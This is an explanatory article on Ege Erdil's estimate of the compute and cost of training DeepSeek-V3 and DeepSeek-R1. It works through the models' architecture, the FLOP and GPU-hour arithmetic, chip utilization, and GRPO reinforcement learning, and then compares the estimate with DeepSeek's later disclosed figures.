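# Ege Erdil's estimate of what DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 cost to train

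## What DeepSeek built and what Erdil set out to estimate

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are large language models from DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is V3 with further training that makes it a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. It roughly matched o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI, on published benchmarks. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3 at under $6 million, and after R1 came out, many people suspected that figure was too low.

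In January 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published an essay on the question by Ege Erdil, then a senior researcher there. Erdil found the accusation implausible because DeepSeek had described V3 in enough detail for an outsider to work out roughly how much computation the training needed, and the company's figure was consistent with that estimate. Erdil also estimated the cost of turning V3 into R1, which DeepSeek had not disclosed at the time.

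The essay ran in a weekly newsletter that Erdil led and mostly wrote. In *Announcing Gradient Updates*, Erdil (2024) said the newsletter would be less formal than a technical report and more substantial than a news brief. According to Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* page, the posts express their authors' own views, not necessarily those of the institute as a whole. In mid-January, about two weeks before the cost essay, Erdil published a companion piece, "How has DeepSeek improved the Transformer architecture?" It is the natural place to start, because counting the arithmetic in a training run requires knowing which parts of the model work on each word.

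### The units

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and V3 has 671 billion of them. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the model predicts each next token in its training text. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens.

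Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and each such operation is one FLOP. Passing a token through the model takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter used, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes more because the computer also has to calculate the corrections.

The other unit is the GPU hour, which is one GPU in use for one hour. A GPU is the kind of processor that does this arithmetic. DeepSeek reports a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which uses 49,152 GPU hours a day. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, made for China to comply with US export rules. The cost of a run is its GPU hours multiplied by the rental price per GPU hour.

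An outsider can estimate the FLOP used in training from the model's design and the amount of training text, but only the company can count its GPU hours. Erdil checks DeepSeek's reported GPU hours against such an estimate. Because chips have a top speed, a figure that was far too low would imply more arithmetic than the chips could have done in that time.

### The plain Transformer

V3 is a Transformer, the design behind most current language models. A Transformer is a stack of layers, and each token passes through them as a list of numbers. V3 has 61 layers and a list of 7,168 numbers for each token, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Every layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

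According to a reader's summary in *1 bookmark for 2025-01-30* (2025), Erdil's companion essay covers three departures from the standard design. DeepSeek compressed what attention has to store, split the feed-forward blocks into many small networks, and trained the model to predict two tokens ahead instead of one. These changes save different resources, and only splitting the feed-forward blocks greatly reduces the cost of training.

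### Multi-head latent attention

In each layer, V3 has 128 attention heads running in parallel. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the head multiplies that token's query with the key of each earlier token to get a score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the earlier tokens' values.

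The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so servers keep them in memory, in the KV cache, rather than compute them again for every new token. The cache's size is a problem. With 128 heads and 128 numbers in each key and each value, an ordinary Transformer of V3's shape would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. At 2 bytes per number and 61 layers, that comes to about 4 megabytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens, about the longest V3 accepts, would fill roughly 500 gigabytes, and the chips would have to read all of it again for each new token.

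Most developers deal with this through grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 series, has 128 heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, and 126 layers. Its cache takes

8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 126 layers × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes per token,

or about 516 kB.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) goes about it differently. The layer multiplies the token's 7,168 numbers by a matrix that squeezes them into 512, and the server stores only this short "latent" list. Two further matrices can expand it into separate keys and values for all 128 heads. The server also stores one extra key of 64 numbers, which all heads share and which encodes the token's position in the text. The dimensions in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* then give

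(512 + 64) numbers × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token.

This agrees with the 70 kB that DeepSeek later published, as TechNode's *DeepSeek reveals cost cutting methods for V3 large model training* (2025) reports. It is about a seventh of what Llama 3.1 405B needs. For the text of 128,000 tokens, the cache takes up 9 gigabytes, compared with 66 for Llama.

Sharing keys and values between heads tends to make a model somewhat worse. Under MLA, each head still has its own keys and values, though all of them must be computed from the same 512 numbers. DeepSeek introduced MLA in May 2024 with its previous model, V2, and reported that it performed better than grouped-query attention in experiments that changed only the attention method. Erdil cited these results in the cost essay and wrote that it was unclear how far to trust them, but that MLA might have contributed to V3's quality.

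MLA also requires more arithmetic. When the model generates text, the server folds the expanding matrices into the query and the output instead of expanding the stored lists. Each head then works directly on the compressed lists, which are longer than an ordinary key or value. Erdil estimated that attention takes as much arithmetic as all the active parameters together at around 5,000 earlier tokens for V3, compared with around 50,000 for Llama 3 70B.

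Simple arithmetic reproduces both numbers. For each earlier token, each of V3's 128 heads does 576 multiply-adds to compute the attention score and 512 to compute the average. The total across all heads and 61 layers is about 8.5 million. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, at one multiply-add each, and 37 billion divided by 8.5 million is about 4,400. The same calculation for Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers, 64 heads and 128 numbers per key and value, gives about 53,000. The extra arithmetic hardly matters for pretraining, where DeepSeek used short texts and the training software can expand the keys and values. It matters for R1, because its reinforcement learning had the model write very long answers.

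So MLA mainly saves memory when people use the model. It has little effect on the cost of pretraining, though it also compresses the queries in a similar way, which frees some memory during training.

### Mixture of experts

The feed-forward blocks hold nearly all of V3's parameters. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every token passes through the whole block. DeepSeek kept the first three layers dense and split the block in each of the other 58 layers into 257 small networks called experts. One of them, the shared expert, processes every token. The other 256 are routed experts, and each token goes to only 8 of them.

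To choose experts for a token, the layer computes a score between 0 and 1 for each routed expert, which reflects how well the token's list of numbers matches the expert's own list. The 8 experts with the highest scores process the token. The layer weights their outputs in proportion to the scores and adds the output of the shared expert.

As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. A dense model of the same total size would need about 18 times as much arithmetic per token. The gap is smaller for real dense models. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the training compute per token that DeepSeek's engineers later published: 250 billion FLOP for V3, 394 billion for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. This is the saving that matters for Erdil's estimate,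 because someone who multiplied by 671 billion instead of 37 billion would overestimate the training compute by a factor of 18 and have good reason to call DeepSeek's figure impossible.

A server has to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory, whichever experts the next token uses, and DeepSeek acknowledges that the number of chips it recommends for running V3 could burden small teams. During training, the experts are spread across many chips, and sending tokens between chips also takes time.

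Routing can also become too uneven. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early in training improves more, so it scores higher and receives still more tokens. Eventually a few experts process almost all the tokens and the other experts' parameters are wasted, which researchers call routing collapse. Developers usually prevent this by adding an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use, to the prediction error that training minimises. This works, but it makes the model's predictions somewhat worse because training no longer adjusts the parameters for prediction alone.

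DeepSeek gave each routed expert an adjustable bias instead. The layer adds this bias to the expert's score when selecting the 8 experts, but not when weighting their outputs. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded expert by the same amount. The shared expert needs no balancing because it processes every token, and it can learn patterns common to all texts.

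DeepSeek calls this method "auxiliary-loss-free", though it kept a very small penalty, with a weight of 0.0001, against extreme imbalance within a single text. To test the method, DeepSeek trained a model of 229 billion parameters twice, once with the usual penalties and once with the biases. The biases raised the score from 40.2 to 46.3 on the programming test HumanEval and from 70.7 to 74.5 on the school mathematics test GSM8K, but lowered it from 68.3 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

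A smaller experiment in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* suggests that the gain comes from balancing the load less strictly, rather than from dropping the penalty. In models of 1 billion parameters, a penalty that evened out the load within each text led to a prediction error of 2.258. The error was 2.253 with the biases, and also with a penalty that evened out the load only over a whole batch of texts. When the load doesn't have to be even within each text, a text about chemistry can rely heavily on a few experts, which lets those experts specialise.

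### Checking the parameter count

Before relying on the 671 billion and the 37 billion, Erdil checked that the stated design really produces a model of that size. DeepSeek published V3's parameters together with a configuration file that lists the dimensions, so anyone can repeat the sum. An expert consists of three matrices of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers, about 44 million parameters. For the routed experts this gives

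58 layers × 256 experts × 3 matrices × 2,048 × 7,168 = 653 billion

in Erdil's figures (653.9 billion before rounding). The rest of the model has to fit into the remaining 17 billion.

It does, and the same method also gives the number of active parameters, which Erdil's sum did not cover. The table applies the method to the whole model.

| Part of V3 | Parameters (billions) | Active for one token (billions) |
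|---|---|---|
| Routed experts, 8 of 256 active | 653.9 | 20.4 |
| Shared experts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Attention, 61 layers | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| First three feed-forward blocks, token tables, routing | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Total | 671.0 | 36.6 |

The token tables convert tokens into lists of numbers and back. Both totals match what DeepSeek states, which confirms the size of the model and how much of it each token uses. A FLOP estimate also needs the number of training tokens. A configuration file doesn't record that number, so Erdil had to judge whether DeepSeek's statement was reasonable.

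### Multi-token prediction

An ordinary language model learns to predict the next token. DeepSeek added a module to V3, essentially one more Transformer layer, that learns to predict the token after that. The module combines the main model's final list of numbers for a position with the next token from the training text. Errors in this second prediction counted towards training with a weight of 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the rest.

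The module is meant to help the model learn more from the same text. In DeepSeek's comparison on a model of 229 billion parameters, it raised HumanEval from 44.5 to 53.7 and GSM8K from 72.3 to 74.0. MMLU fell slightly, from 67.5 to 66.6, and the model's ability to predict text barely changed. As Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) point out in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, the comparison holds the amount of text constant and ignores the extra training time. For V3, the module's own active parameters and its second use of the output table add about 1.6 billion, or 4%, to the model's 37 billion active parameters. An estimate that leaves out the module is therefore slightly too low, but the error is much smaller than the other uncertainties.

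DeepSeek can drop the module after training or use it to generate text faster. When it is used this way, the module drafts the token after next, and the main model checks the draft during its next pass. If the main model accepts the draft, it has produced two tokens in one pass. DeepSeek found that the main model accepted 85 to 90% of drafts, which made V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast. The module also explains why the programmer Simon Willison, writing when V3 came out, gave a slightly higher parameter count of 685 billion. That figure is the size of the published files, which include the module.

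### How much credit Erdil gave DeepSeek

Erdil considered these designs real advances and a large part of why V3 performed so well for its training compute. The cost essay also argued that R1 was less of a sudden leap than the public thought. DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients during 2024, and most of the difficulty lay in having a good, cheap and fast base model. Even so, Erdil's best guess was that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency.

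Epoch AI's later newsletter *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gave a similar assessment. It credited DeepSeek with "great research taste" for MLA and for GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1, but said that many of the most notable innovations had come from the companies with the most compute.

DeepSeek kept some of V3's design in V4, from April 2026, and replaced the rest. V4 is still a mixture of experts, but with a new formula for the routing scores, according to *Primers • DeepSeek V4*. DeepSeek still aimed for a smaller attention cache but changed the method. Sebastian Raschka, in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, counts V4's compressed attention among the new designs.

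## Estimating the compute and cost of the V3 pretraining run

With the number of active parameters confirmed, the compute estimate takes one multiplication. In the Epoch AI essay, Erdil counted 6 FLOP for each active parameter and each training token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which Erdil rounded down to 3 × 10²⁴.

The 6 comes from the three multiplications that training performs for each parameter matrix. In the forward pass, the layer multiplies its input by the matrix to get its output. The backward pass needs two more multiplications of the same size. One computes how the prediction error depends on the layer's input, which the training algorithm needs to adjust the layers below. The other computes how the error depends on the matrix itself, which the algorithm uses to adjust that matrix. Each multiplication takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total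 is 6.

The rule leaves out the part of attention that compares a token with earlier tokens, because that part uses no parameters. During pretraining, the software can expand the compressed keys and values, so each head does 192 multiply-adds per earlier token for the score and 128 for the average. Across 128 heads and 61 layers, that comes to 5 million FLOP per earlier token, or 15 million with the backward pass. DeepSeek pretrained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, in which a token has about 2,048 others before it on average. Attention therefore adds about 31 billion FLOP per token to the 222 billion from the parameters. The total, 253 billion, is close to the 250 billion that DeepSeek's engineers later published. Their figure puts the whole run at 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 13% more than the rule gives.

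### Hours and dollars

DeepSeek reported that each trillion tokens took 180,000 H800 hours. For the full training text this gives

14.8 × 180,000 = 2.664 million GPU hours,

or about 54 days on 2,048 chips (Erdil's 55 days comes from rounding). At $2 an hour, pretraining cost $5.3 million. The FLOP count plays no part in this figure.

DeepSeek's own total is slightly higher because it includes two short stages after pretraining. The first taught V3 to handle longer texts, up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 128,000, and used 119,000 GPU hours. The batch sizes in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* imply that this stage covered about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining amount, and took roughly five times as many hours per token as pretraining. Much of the difference comes from attention, which more than triples the arithmetic per token with texts this long. The other stage, post-training,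 turned the model into a usable assistant and took only 5,000 hours. Together the three stages took 2.788 million hours, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek noted that this excludes earlier research and experiments.

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so it is worth seeing how much depends on it.

| Price per GPU hour | Pretraining only | All three stages |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $4.00 million | $4.18 million |
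| $2.00 | $5.33 million | $5.58 million |
| $3.00 | $7.99 million | $8.36 million |

For comparison, Spheron, which rents out GPUs, listed the H100 at $2.20 to $2.65 an hour in November 2026. A different rental price could plausibly change the total by a few million dollars, but not by a factor of ten.

### How hard the chips worked

To test the hours, Erdil calculated the model FLOP utilization (MFU), which is the arithmetic the training needed divided by what the chips could have done in the same time at full speed. Erdil assumed a top speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second:

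3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.5 × 10¹⁵) = 23%.

An MFU of 23% gives no reason to doubt the reported hours. An MFU above 100% would have shown that they were impossible, and one close to 100% would have been very suspicious.

The top speed depends on the number format and the version of the chip. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8, which uses 8 bits per number and runs twice as fast as the more common 16-bit format, BF16. Erdil assumed the PCIe version of the chip, a card that fits a standard server slot. Lenovo Press lists that card at 3,026 trillion FLOP per second in FP8. This figure assumes that the chip can skip half the work because the numbers are zeros. The top speed for ordinary training is half as high, as Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page notes for the closely related H100. That gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the figure Erdil used.

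DeepSeek actually used the faster SXM version of the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this four months after Erdil's essay, but the V3 report had already suggested it. The report describes servers with eight GPUs connected by NVLink and NVSwitch, Nvidia's fast links within a server, and lists 132 "streaming multiprocessors", the blocks that do the arithmetic, for the H800. Spheron's specifications list 132 for the SXM version of the H100 and 114 for the PCIe version.

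*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) calculates the H100 SXM's peak 16-bit speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second, based on 132 streaming multiprocessors that each do 4,096 FLOP per clock cycle at 1.83 billion cycles per second. FP8 doubles that to about 1,980 trillion, and *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models* (2026) gives the same FP8 speed for the H800. With this peak, Erdil's utilization estimate falls from 23% to 17%.

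Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, published a utilization of 38.9%, more than twice Erdil's estimate. Nearly all of the gap arises because they divided by the peak BF16 speed, although most of the multiplications ran in FP8. They also counted the computation used for attention.

| FLOP counted | Peak speed used | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | FP8, PCIe version (Erdil) | 23% |
| Parameters only | FP8, SXM version | 17% |
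| Parameters and attention | FP8, SXM version | 19% |
| Parameters and attention | BF16, SXM version (DeepSeek) | 39% |

DeepSeek also gave a figure of 43.7%, which includes comparisons with later tokens that the model is not allowed to see. All of these figures describe the same run at the same speed. The BF16 figure is useful for comparing V3 with models trained in BF16, while the FP8 figures show how far the chips were from their limit. Combining the 39% with the FP8 peak would wrongly give only 1.3 million GPU hours for pretraining, half the reported number.

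### Why the run cost so much

At full FP8 speed, pretraining would have taken about 460,000 GPU hours and cost less than $1 million. Erdil therefore thought the real mystery was "why it was so expensive", rather than why it was so cheap. Erdil attributed the extra cost to the time it takes to move tokens between chips.

DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 routed experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. A token's list of 7,168 numbers has to reach the GPUs that hold its 8 experts, and the results have to come back, in each of the 58 layers with experts. Erdil first estimated the data sent on the outward trip, at 2 bytes per number:

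2 bytes × 8 experts × 7,168 numbers × 58 layers × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁰ bytes.

Erdil then supposed, pessimistically, that all of it crosses InfiniBand, the network between servers, which carries about 50 gigabytes per second for each GPU:

10²⁰ bytes ÷ (2,048 × 50 gigabytes per second) ≈ 11 days 7 hours.

That covers only one step of the exchange. The results also have to be sent back, and the backward pass repeats both trips. Four trips of equal size would take 45 days. Erdil allowed more for the return trips and concluded that communication alone could easily take longer than the whole 55-day run.

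DeepSeek reduced this traffic by sending each token to at most four servers. The layer adds up the two highest expert scores on each server, picks the four servers with the highest sums, and chooses the 8 experts from those. A token crosses InfiniBand once per server, so the slow network carries at most four copies instead of eight. Inside each server, NVLink, which is about three times as fast, passes the token to the right GPUs. DeepSeek also sent the outgoing lists in FP8, at 1 byte per number, though it kept 16 bits for the results. Together, the two changes cut Erdil's figure of 11 days for the outward trip to less than 3.

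By DeepSeek's estimate, the remaining communication still took about as long as the computation, so the work would have taken roughly twice as long if the GPUs had waited for every transfer. A scheduling method called DualPipe avoids most of the waiting. Each GPU handles two small batches at once, one in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, and computes on one while the other's data is in transit.

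To hide the traffic, however, DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 blocks to manage communication, giving up 15% of the chip's capacity for arithmetic. In timings from Zhao and colleagues, GPUs also spent about 2 seconds of a 19.9-second training step idle, waiting for work from other GPUs. Small experts also mean small matrices, which the chips process less efficiently. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication took up about 70% of the running time for the dense Llama 3 405B but less than 50% for V3. So a mixture of experts saves less money in practice than its FLOP count suggests.

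### Is V3 too good for its compute?

Some sceptics doubted the figure of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP because V3 performs so well. Erdil discussed the comparison with Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took around twice as much compute to train and does significantly worse on benchmarks. This could suggest that DeepSeek used more compute than it admitted.

Erdil replied that algorithms had improved. Llama 3 70B lacks many of V3's design changes, so it should get less out of each FLOP. Erdil knew less about the training data but suspected that DeepSeek's was also better than Meta's.

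The size of the gap is not unusual for this kind of change. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier mixture of experts, the Switch Transformer, which trained about seven times as fast as a dense model with the same FLOP per token. They also compare V3 with the larger Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU hours, 11 times as many as V3, for similar or worse results. They warn that differences in chips and in other algorithms affect this comparison. The comparison also can't help verify V3's GPU hours, because they took that figure from DeepSeek.

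DeepSeek's own benchmark results give some support to Erdil's guess about data. Before post-training, V3 scored 61.6 on the mathematics test MATH, against 49.0 for Llama 3.1 405B, and 65.2 against 54.9 on the programming test HumanEval. V3 beat Llama on every mathematics and programming test in the comparison, and DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code in its training text since V2. V3's largest leads were on exams wholly or partly in Chinese, such as C-Eval, where it scored 90.1 against 72.5. Chinese is one of the two main languages of its training text. But Llama was slightly better at predicting ordinary text, and clearly better on the reading comprehension test RACE-High, at 56.8 against 51.3. A better choice of text could produce this pattern without any hidden compute. Nobody has measured how much of V3's advantage comes from design and how much from data, so Erdil's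 reply shows only that the reported compute is plausible.

### What the calculation can confirm

V3's published files confirm its parameter count, but the number of training tokens and the number of GPU hours are known only from DeepSeek's own statements. Erdil's calculation tests whether these two figures are consistent with each other and with the hardware. It would have shown a claim of 400,000 GPU hours to be impossible, and a claim of 1 million would have implied an FP8 utilization of 46%, which is hard to believe for this kind of model.

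The utilization check could not have shown whether DeepSeek had understated both its token count and its GPU hours by the same factor. If DeepSeek had trained on 29.6 trillion tokens for 5.3 million GPU hours and reported half of each, the calculated utilization would still be 17%. Erdil could only say that 14.8 trillion tokens was reasonable and in line with other models of similar scale.

Good outside evidence now supports the reported speed, at least. Nvidia's engineers ran V3's design on 1,024 H100s and processed 1,412 tokens per second on each GPU, or 197,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, which is 9% more than DeepSeek reported. The conditions were favourable in some respects, since H100s have faster links within a server than DeepSeek's chips and the engineers forced the load to be equal across experts. They also used DeepEP, the communication software DeepSeek had released, and ran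 a speed test rather than a complete training run. Still, the test shows that another team could get close to the claimed speed with DeepSeek's methods, on chips with the same top speed.

A check by the computer scientist William Press is weaker than it looks. In *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, Press (2025) used general formulas for the cost of a Transformer to estimate V3's training at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2.5 million GPU hours and $2.9 million. Press called the agreement with DeepSeek's figure for GPU hours "remarkably good" and attributed the difference in dollars to a higher cost per FLOP than the one used in the formulas.

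Part of the agreement is luck. Press counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation, which halves the total, and assumed that most of the training used texts of 32,000 tokens instead of 4,096, which raises it by about 60%. Correcting both gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches DeepSeek's figure even better. But the hours also depend on the chips' speed, which Press assumed to be 300 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, the corrected total would take 3.4 million hours. Press also compared the 14.8 trillion tokens with a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion. The rule is a guide to how much training text is efficient, so it isn't evidence of how much DeepSeek used.

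Internal Nvidia records give the same figure for V3's training compute as DeepSeek's report, but the wording suggests that Nvidia's staff copied it from DeepSeek. John Moolenaar, who chairs a US congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, quoted the records in a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary about Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). He quoted a statement that V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training", which matches the abstract of DeepSeek's report word for word. Another phrase he quoted, about the "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", also appears in the report. Nvidia's staff may have known from working with DeepSeek that the number was right, but the letter cites no measurement of their own.

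## Estimating the cost of R1's reinforcement learning and checking it against DeepSeek's later figures

DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers to questions, software scores them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Erdil had no GPU hours from DeepSeek to check for this training, so he had to estimate how many answers the model wrote and how much arithmetic each one took.

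Most of the calculation concerns R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model (the version before post-training). R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek used it as a step toward R1.

### How GRPO works

DeepSeek's method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on an earlier mathematics model. One round goes like this:

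1. The model writes a group of answers to each question in a batch.
2. Software gives every answer a reward. For R1-Zero it followed fixed rules, such as comparing the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution or running a program against test cases.
3. For each answer, the software calculates an "advantage", which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

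The formula for the advantage is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question. The 4 correct answers earn a reward of 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is why Erdil thought a good base model mattered so much. It solves some of the hard questions from the start, so fewer groups of answers are wasted.

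GRPO also limits how much training can alter the model. It caps the effect of large changes in an answer's probability and penalises the model for differing from an earlier copy of itself, called the reference model.

The more common method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers instead, so it doesn't need the second model. It still requires generating several answers to every question, which takes a lot of computation.

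### Erdil's formula

In the Epoch AI essay, Erdil estimated the compute for R1-Zero as

steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × 37 billion × 8 FLOP.

A step here is one adjustment of the parameters. The last factor is 8 instead of the 6 used for pretraining because MLA requires extra arithmetic when the model writes text. For answers of about 4,000 tokens, Erdil took this extra arithmetic to equal the arithmetic for the 37 billion active parameters, which doubles the forward pass from 2 FLOP to 4. The backward pass starts from a finished answer, so it avoids most of the extra arithmetic and stays at about 4 FLOP.

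The factor of 8 is a reasonable round number, though it may be slightly high. If every answer were 4,000 tokens long, a token would have about 2,000 tokens of its answer before it on average, which would give a factor of about 7. But answers vary in length, and the long ones raise the factor because they contain a larger share of the tokens and need more attention arithmetic.

Erdil took two of the inputs from graphs in the original version of DeepSeek's paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025): about 8,000 steps, and an average of around 4,000 tokens per answer over the whole run. The paper didn't give the number of questions or answers per step, so he borrowed 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question from *DeepSeekMath*. *DeepSeekMath* also adjusted its model only once per round of answers. Several adjustments on the same answers would have added another term to the formula.

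With these values, the model writes

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 = 524 million answers,

which at 4,000 tokens each come to 2.1 trillion tokens. Multiplying by 37 billion and 8 gives 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP (Erdil's essay has 6.1), or 19% of the compute for V3's pretraining. If the chips worked as efficiently as they had in pretraining, this would take about 500,000 GPU hours and cost $1 million.

Erdil warned that the batch size was the largest source of uncertainty. DeepSeek could easily have used 512 questions per step, for example, which would halve his estimate.

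### Two checks that could not catch the main error

The $1 million estimate assumes the same chip utilization (MFU) as in pretraining, which Erdil had put at 23%. Reinforcement learning would have cost as much as pretraining only if utilization had been about five times lower, around 5%. Erdil used two checks to judge whether that was realistic.

One concerned time. A model writes the tokens of an answer one after another, and each round has to wait for the previous one. With 8,000 rounds of 4,000 tokens, the model has to write 32 million tokens in sequence. DeepSeek's public service produced about 50 tokens per second for each user, and at that speed the sequence takes

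32 million ÷ 50 = 640,000 seconds, or 7.4 days.

The arithmetic alone would have taken 2,048 chips about 10 days at the pretraining utilization, so generating the answers sequentially didn't seem to leave the chips idle for long.

The other check used DeepSeek's prices for V3, which were $1.10 per million output tokens normally and $0.30 during a discount period. If DeepSeek didn't sell below cost, generating 2 trillion tokens should have cost at most $2.2 million at the full price, or about $600,000 at the discounted one. The lower figure roughly fits the estimate of $1 million, which also covers the backward pass. Erdil concluded that utilization couldn't realistically have been low enough to make reinforcement learning as expensive as pretraining.

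Neither check tests the number of answers, so neither would have caught an error in the batch size. The time check leaves out the number of answers because the model writes all the answers in a round at once. The price check uses the same 2 trillion tokens as the estimate, so it can only test the cost per token.

### The later stages of R1

To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, some of which were cleaned-up answers from R1-Zero. It then ran another phase of reinforcement learning. Erdil knew little about this phase and considered doubling the $1 million estimate to allow for it.

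DeepSeek next used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 examples of reasoning, added 200,000 other examples, and trained the base model on all of them. Erdil assumed 8,000 tokens per example, or 6.4 billion tokens in total, and treated the cost as negligible. His essay did not count R1's final phase of reinforcement learning, which used questions of all kinds.

Erdil kept $1 million as the estimate for everything between V3 and R1. The batch size might be too high and the later stages might cost less than R1-Zero, so Erdil judged the figure about as likely to be too high as too low.

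### What DeepSeek disclosed

On 17 September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The paper's supplement gives R1's training cost for the first time, assuming a price of $2 per GPU hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
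| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek used 512 chips, a quarter as many as it used for V3. The R1-Zero run took 198 hours and the R1 run took about 80. The total excludes preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a 30-billion-parameter model with older A100 chips.

Erdil's $1 million estimate was therefore about 3.4 times the sum DeepSeek disclosed. The main conclusion held up, since the disclosed sum is about 5% of what V3 cost. Erdil was also right not to double the estimate, because the R1 run took less than half as many hours as the R1-Zero run. Fine-tuning was as cheap as Erdil had assumed. The fine-tuning examples averaged 5,355 tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times, which would take about 2,000 GPU hours at V3's pretraining speed.

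These are still DeepSeek's own figures. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, but reviewers do not normally inspect a company's computer logs. DeepSeek also hasn't said how many FLOP the training took. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI companies' openness, gave DeepSeek credit for disclosing the hours but not the compute.

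### Two large errors that mostly cancelled

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* contains the batch size that Erdil had to guess. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question:

10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5.3 million answers.

Erdil's inputs imply 524 million, about 98 times as many.

The average length of the answers is less certain. Erdil's average of 4,000 tokens came from the first 8,000 steps. After step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, so later answers were probably longer. An average of 8,000 over the whole run is a generous upper estimate, since the last 2,200 steps would have to average about 23,000 tokens if the earlier ones averaged 4,000. At 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, R1-Zero generated 21 to 43 billion tokens, for which Erdil's formula gives 0.6 to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

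Dividing this by what the chips could have done in 101,000 hours, at the top speed Erdil assumed, gives the utilization:

0.6 to 1.3 × 10²² ÷ (101,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1 to 2%.

That is well below the 5% that Erdil had judged unrealistic. The table compares the two calculations for R1-Zero alone.

| | Erdil's estimate | From DeepSeek's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
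| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Tokens per answer | 4,000 | 4,000 to 8,000 (assumed) |
| FLOP | 6.2 × 10²³ | 0.6 to 1.3 × 10²² |
| MFU | 23% | 1 to 2% |
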